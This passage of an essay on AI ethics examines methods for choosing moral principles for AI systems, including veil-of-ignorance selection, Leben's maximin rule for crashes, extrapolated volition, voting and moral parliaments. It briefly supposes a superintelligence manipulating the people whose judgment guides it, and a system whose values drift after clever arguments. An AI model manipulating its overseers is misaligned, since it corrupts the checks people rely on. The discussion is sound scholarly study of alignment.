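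The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) suggests telling the system to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable people would have seriously disapproved of. The people must all be dead so that the system can't manipulate them. This standard might well prevent a catastrophe, but it still requires selecting people instead of theories, and a group chosen in 1750 might not have objected to slavery.

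### Who writes the list

A developer who writes the list of candidate principles can leave off one that would have won. A company that sells an AI companion might offer two principles for its behaviour: maximise users' reported satisfaction, or follow their instructions exactly. The list doesn't include a principle of encouraging lonely users to see their friends, which would cost the company money. People choosing behind a veil of ignorance could be impartial between users and still pick a principle that suits the company.

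Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, raises a related problem with the veil. Theorists can always produce a hypothetical agreement by assuming away whatever would cause disagreement. But people can then disagree about whether the imagined choice is the right test, which makes the test one more contested moral theory. Suppose somebody claims that people behind a veil would choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm and give passengers no special weight. Others may doubt this, or may ask why the imagined choice matters if most people actually want cars that protect their passengers.

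One good reply is to let others add to the list of options, as Rawls did when he invited libertarians to add their principles. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. This gave the company less control over the options, though the organisers still decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into rules.

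Robinson's discussion suggests a more general reply. Every method of handling moral disagreement forces designers to make contentious choices, which she calls "morally risky design choices", so this is not a problem specific to selection. That seems right, but a company that profits from one outcome is a poor judge of its own choices, so outsiders have good reason to check them.

### A principle for institutions applied to car crashes

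Rawls defended the difference principle for a society's main institutions, and he held that "the correct regulative principle for a thing depends on the nature of that thing". Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, treats this claim as fundamental to Rawls's critique of utilitarianism. The claim also gives developers reason to be cautious about applying his conclusions elsewhere.

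In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2017) applies Rawls's reasoning to self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision. He assumes that self-interested people in a fair bargaining position would use maximin. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. It breaks ties by leximin, comparing the next-lowest chances in turn, and chooses at random if these are all equal.

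A blog post on the proposal, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), gives the example of a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall and probably kill its passenger.

| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 5% | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 3.97 |

The car brakes because a 5% chance of survival is better than a 1% chance. If the pedestrians' chance of surviving a collision were 1% and the passenger's were 5%, the car would swerve. A small change in the estimates reverses the decision, although the number of people on each side stays the same.

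Geoff Keeling, who later wrote with Gabriel about alignment, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's rule. A more extreme case shows the difficulty.

| Act | One person's chance | Chance of each of the other ten | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% | 10.01 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 0.22 |

Maximin requires choosing B, which raises one person's chance of survival by one percentage point but makes each of ten people who would have been safe almost certain to die. If the eleven chances are independent, there is about an 80% probability that everyone dies.

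Rawls's own conditions for using maximin do not hold here. The car has estimates of the probabilities, and a person guaranteed a 2% chance of survival cares a great deal about raising it to 100%. Leben also says that the parties have an equal chance of being each person, and uses this to justify comparing the next lowest chances. On that assumption, a party's chance of survival is 91% under A and 2% under B, so Harsanyi's reasoning clearly favours A.

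Leben's rule also depends on comparing chances instead of outcomes. Suppose the car knew who would survive, and the most likely results were one death under A and eleven under B. The worst-off person dies either way, but the second worst-off person lives under A, so the same rule would choose A.

Leben replies to this kind of objection that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. This is probably true, but some results are much harder to accept than others. He has a better answer to the charge that he misapplies a principle meant for institutions. In *Ethics for Robots*, he argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that Rawls's approach leads to maximin as the solution. If so, the principle is not only about institutions. But he would then have to explain why self-interested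 people would agree to a rule that leaves each of them with a 2% chance when they could have had 91%.

Someone who favours selection can give up maximin for cars and still keep the method by repeating the choice with a new list of principles and facts about traffic, much as Gabriel expects people to choose different principles for different kinds of AI. This is the most promising reply for a system with one job. It is harder to apply to a language model that helps the same person with a tenancy dispute and a medical decision, because somebody has to decide which principle covers which request.

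### Doubts about the judgments used as a test

People who select a principle usually check it against their considered moral judgments. Dale and Saad examine a reason for distrusting those judgments, which they introduce with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that you once took a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

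Some of these arguments are about particular beliefs, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals. If that belief comes from a tribal tendency, a principle that AI systems should ignore animal suffering could fit nearly everyone's considered judgments and still be badly wrong. A veil of ignorance wouldn't reveal the mistake unless the parties thought they might represent animals.

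The method of selection is also vulnerable. Dale and Saad note that evolution may have favoured certain beliefs about fairness because they made cooperation possible, and that this could affect which procedures we are entitled to regard as fair.

A constructivist might reply that there is no moral truth independent of a suitable procedure, so evolution cannot have led us away from such a truth. Dale and Saad answer that constructivism is itself a claim about morality, and that evolution could have misled us about it too. But an argument that debunks every moral belief gives no reason to prefer another method to selection. Even a developer who tells a system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, relies on the judgment that this is the right instruction. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial.

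Narrower arguments are less destructive, and reflective equilibrium can accommodate them. Someone who learns that a judgment has a suspicious origin can give it less weight, as a court gives less weight to a witness whom one side has paid.

It is hard to say how readily a machine should revise its values. A system that never revised them might keep human prejudices forever, while one that revised them whenever it met a clever argument could become dangerous. Dale and Saad would rather it revised too little than too much, since a wrong change of values could cause a catastrophe, while overseers may be able to correct a missed insight later.

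### Moral, compromise and epistemic solutions

Robinson sorts methods for handling moral disagreement in AI into three kinds. Suppose people disagree about whether the law should require seat belts, because some care most about saving lives and others about personal freedom.

- A moral solution applies a theory or principle and largely ignores who thinks what. Choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance belongs here, since the result may match nobody's actual opinion.
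- A compromise solution uses people's opinions as inputs to a fair method of decision, which might lead to a small fine for not wearing a belt.
- An epistemic solution treats the opinions as evidence about what is morally right, and acts on that evidence.

Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest. A developer who simply picks a theory can't justify it to those who reject it, and one who waits for agreement has no basis for choosing when people disagree.

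### Deriving principles from the logic of action

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) propose a moral solution that needs no list of theories in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They start from what they call the universality of reason, the principle that if certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security, and I could no longer get away with it. So I cannot consistently act on my reasons while supposing that everyone else who has them does too.

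Kim and colleagues express this test in formal logic. Let C(a) be agent a's reasons and A(a) the action. The plan passes only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

In words, a can rationally believe it possible that a's reasons still apply and a acts on them when everyone with those reasons regards them as justifying the action. The test is derived from logic, but we need observation to tell whether a plan passes it. For example, an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time fails the test if other drivers would start ignoring sirens once all ambulance drivers did the same.

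They derive two more principles from the same starting point. One forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The other requires an agent to choose, among the actions that pass the remaining tests, one he can rationally believe will produce the most total utility.

The requirement to maximise total utility involves a selection. If I value happiness, consistency may commit me to valuing everyone's happiness, but it doesn't determine how to combine gains to some people with losses to others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one might instead maximise the lowest utility, as Rawls's difference principle suggests, or mix the two. They assume simple maximisation because it simplifies the exposition and seems close enough for many practical purposes. But in the case of the eleven people, maximising total utility favours A and maximising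 the lowest utility favours B, so a car's designer would have to choose between the two principles. The logic of action might rule out the theft and the misuse of the siren without settling that choice.

### Extrapolating what people would want

Because developers might lock in a mistaken theory, Bostrom proposes that they specify values indirectly. They would describe a way of finding out what is good and leave the system to carry it out. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. The system would predict what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

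Suppose a town wants to drain a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes, but the residents don't know that the marsh prevents floods. A system that followed their present wishes would drain it, while one that followed their extrapolated wishes would look for another way to control the mosquitoes. Like a compromise solution, extrapolation starts from real people's wishes, but it follows a hypothetical agreement.

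Yudkowsky's method avoids a list of moral theories, but somebody has to decide whose wishes count. If only living adults count, the result may neglect children, future people and animals, unless the adults would come to care about them. Somebody also has to define how those wishes are improved. A person might reach different convictions depending on whether they hear the arguments for a religion before or after the arguments against it, and "knowing more" doesn't determine which order is right. Dale and Saad add that debunking arguments could change which extrapolations count as coherent.

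The answer would also be hard to check. If a system reported that people would want something shocking after long reflection, it would be hard for the developers to tell whether this was a real moral discovery or a faulty prediction. Yudkowsky himself later said that the idea was not a suitable goal for the first advanced AI.

Bostrom considers telling the system to do what is morally right. This would remove the need to decide whose wishes count, but it assumes there is a moral truth for the system to find, and following it might require sacrifices that people would never accept. He also considers a combination in which the system follows people's extrapolated wishes as long as the result is morally permissible.

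### Voting and generating new options

Compromise solutions work from people's actual opinions, and Robinson reports that they are the most popular kind among AI researchers. The simplest is a vote. For example, patients could vote on three principles for the hospital's waiting list.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Greatest benefit first |
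| 35% | Greatest benefit first | Longest wait first | Sickest first |
| 25% | Longest wait first | Greatest benefit first | Sickest first |

If the principle with the most first choices wins, the hospital treats the sickest first. If the top two go to a second round, "greatest benefit first" wins by 60% to 40%. If the principles are compared in pairs, "longest wait first" beats each of the others. The voters and the list of principles are the same each time, so whoever picks the voting method decides which principle wins.

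Kim and colleagues object to learning values from what people happen to think or do, because facts about people's opinions do not show what ought to happen. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon began repeating racist messages. A supporter of voting can answer that the votes are only inputs and that a moral premise about fair procedures gives the result its authority. This is a good answer, but it means a compromise solution also starts from a moral ideal.

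Generative social choice tries to remove the fixed list. Fish and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2023, had people write down their opinions freely and used a language model to propose statements that would represent them. With 100 people and room for five statements, the method works roughly like this:

1. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would support as strongly as possible, judging the group by its least enthusiastic member.
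2. The procedure assigns the statement to those 20 people and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search among the people who remain, until everyone has a statement.

If the model searched and predicted perfectly, the method would guarantee a kind of proportional representation. No group of 20 people could all rate the same alternative statement at or above a given level and their own assigned statements below it. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of the 100 people who judged the five statements felt mostly or perfectly represented.

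This improves on a short list written by a developer, since a statement that nobody had formulated before can win. But the organisers still choose the participants and the question, and the language model's training affects which statements it can generate. Somebody also has to choose or combine the five statements when a single decision is needed. A developer can let each user pick a different style of chatbot, but a hospital needs one rule for its waiting list.

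### Weighing theories instead of choosing one

Epistemic solutions avoid relying entirely on a single moral theory. In the simplest version, a system assigns each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and chooses the action with the highest expected moral value. The system can treat disagreement among people as evidence when setting these credences.

Suppose that, in the collision with eleven people, a system gives some credence to maximising expected survivors and the rest to maximin. On the first theory, A is better by 9.79 expected survivors, and on the second, B is better by one percentage point, or 0.01. If the system adds these figures, weighted by credence, it chooses B only if its credence in maximin is above about 99.9%. A defender of maximin could reasonably object to a scale on which the theory hardly ever affects the choice. If the system instead treats the gap between A and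 B as equally important on each theory, it chooses B once its credence in maximin passes 50%. Neither theory determines which scale is right, so the designer has to decide.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed a way around this, called a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. They only have to know which issues matter most to their own theory. For instance, the maximin delegates might give way on one kind of collision in return for a guaranteed minimum in the hospital's rules. Designers must still choose the voting rules and decide which theories get delegates, and they can't include a theory that nobody has thought of.

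Dale and Saad propose a different kind of parliament, whose members are AI systems with diverse outlooks. It can act only when most or all members agree, on the assumption that a bad argument is unlikely to mislead them all at once. In their example, three copies of a language model represent a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters show them invented evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. They then ask the models whether to kill a person, who is in fact imaginary, in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against prevents the killing.

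This parliament is designed to do nothing when it cannot agree. That is sensible when waiting is safe, but Dale and Saad acknowledge exceptions such as highway driving, where a car whose parliament cannot agree could still hit somebody.

Robinson doubts that epistemic solutions are automatically the safest. People who disagree about morality often also disagree about what counts as evidence, unlike people who disagree about whether a cinema is open. She recommends choosing the method with the least moral risk in each case, and accepts that this favours no kind of solution in general.

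### What developers have written down

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does not adopt a single ethical theory. Anthropic wants Claude to spread its confidence over different moral views and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of one another. This is close to an epistemic solution and includes something like reflective equilibrium. Anthropic mentions the veil of ignorance and the golden rule as aids to moral thinking, but does not use the veil to select the constitution's principles.

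Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and says parts of it may prove badly mistaken. For now, it also ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgment, because training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing. This approach responds to Bostrom's worry by giving priority to correcting mistakes.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies mainly on an order of authority, which settles whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's own basic rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build products with the model, then those of users. OpenAI does not derive this order from an ethical theory or from a choice behind a veil of ignorance. The company has revised the document several times since 2024. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from different countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Model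 Spec and changed some passages as a result.

Both companies therefore accept that their first choice of principles may have been wrong. But each decides for itself when to revise its document and which criticisms to accept, so a user who thinks the list left out the right principle can only try to persuade the company.
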